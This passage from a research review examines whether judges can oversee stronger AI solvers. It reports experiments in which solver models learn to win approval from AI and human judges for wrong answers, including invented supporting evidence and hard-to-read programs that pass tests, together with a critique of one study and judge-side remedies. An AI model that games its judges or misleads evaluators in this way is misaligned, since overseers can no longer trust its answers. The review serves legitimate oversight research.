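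Training has the same effect as selection, since it makes answers like the approved ones more common. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without much reasoning. This left room for a large gap, because the approval rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason at length, it got 84% right and the gap was only about 9 points. Approval is therefore most misleading on tasks near the limit of the solver's ability.

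The new wrong answers also fooled judges that were not used in the training. Google's Gemma model accepted 76% of the wrong answers produced before the training and 92% of those produced after it. For a panel of three models from different companies, which approved an answer only if all three did, the rate rose from 44% to 55%. The models tended to accept the same wrong answers, so their mistakes were not independent in the way Weaver's calculation assumes.

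Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's. On these problems, the judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, down from 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. A small judge that usually failed at the programming problems did slightly worse under the rule, with the difference after selection widening from 59 to 64 points. The rule helps a capable judge use its ability, but it can't help an overseer who has no idea how to solve the problem.

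Solvers can learn to win approval for wrong answers even from judges larger than themselves. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics with fixed AI judges, in 12 pairings. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the solver, and some were 16 times larger. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. In one pairing, approval rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. As a control, Wang rewarded the solvers for correct answers instead. This raised the larger solver's accuracy by about 5 points but made no clear difference to the smaller one's.

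One judge, almost five times the solver's size, approved a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less often, but the best one still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Twelve pairings were too few for Wang to determine whether a judge's own quality or its lead over the solver matters more.

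An optimiser can find a judge's weaknesses without guidance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording the judge favoured, although nothing in its history had pointed to that weakness. The developers rewrote the judge's instructions, but this did not fix the problem.

### People under the same pressure

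The best-known experiment with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's approval.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and defended its choice. They trained it with two different reward models. In the second, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This reward stood in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge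 the results. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task | Judges' errors, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
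| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a judge had written. Before training, judges on the reading task had done only a little better than chance, so the reading results apply to judges who were already struggling.

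These results may also be due in large part to faults in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never saw the texts. Under these conditions, the solver couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the solver could only learn to be persuasive. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer solver and the full texts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

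The original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people in a hurry can't check long texts either. But their paper doesn't mention the omission and presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human-judge study, the version with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

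The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the reward model the information it needs. They are better evidence about an overseer who rewards answers without being able to tell whether they are right, since the solver then has little to gain from being right. Zhou's judges could see the whole problem and were still fooled, so missing information is not the only reason judges are fooled. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

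### How large a gap the experiments cover

The claim about oversight concerns solvers far beyond any human expert, but the experiments deal with a modest lead. Engels and colleagues made their main predictions for a gap of 400 points, at which people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. In chess, Komodo's lead over Carlsen was already larger, at 476 points, though the two scales measure different things and the comparison is rough.

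Researchers also need to know the right answers in order to score the judge. A common design, called sandwiching, uses a model that knows more than the non-expert judges but less than some experts. The judges oversee the model with AI help, and the experts then assess how well they did. The design stops working when no expert knows more than the model, which is when overseers would need it most.

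Many of the judges also lacked information rather than ability, because they couldn't see the text or had only three minutes to read it. A debater can make up for a missing text by quoting it, and an employer can give reviewers more time. Quotes and extra time wouldn't help a judge who reads the whole argument and can't follow it.

The puzzle experiment is the best evidence that a critic can help a judge that lacks ability. Gemini 3 Flash saw everything but could solve only one puzzle in eight, and it still judged much better with a critic's help. But an objection to a puzzle answer can be very short, because the critic can point to a place in a grid where the proposed rule fails and the judge can look there. Nobody can find such a place for Barnes and Christiano's hidden errors. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also help with research plans and other work without a clear test, but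 they haven't tried it.

Results differ on what happens as the gap in ability between judge and solver widens. Song and colleagues found that a judge adds less as the solver gets stronger, and Engels and colleagues predict that oversight will fail more often. But Elasky and colleagues saw their largest gains in the pairs with the largest differences in solving ability, although those pairs also worked on a different task from the others.

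Formal proofs could provide the correct answers needed to test larger gaps in ability between judge and solver. A solver could argue in ordinary language for or against a mathematical statement that no person can settle, and a weak judge could give a verdict before anyone looked at the solver's Lean proof. Checking that proof in Lean would then show whether the judge was right.
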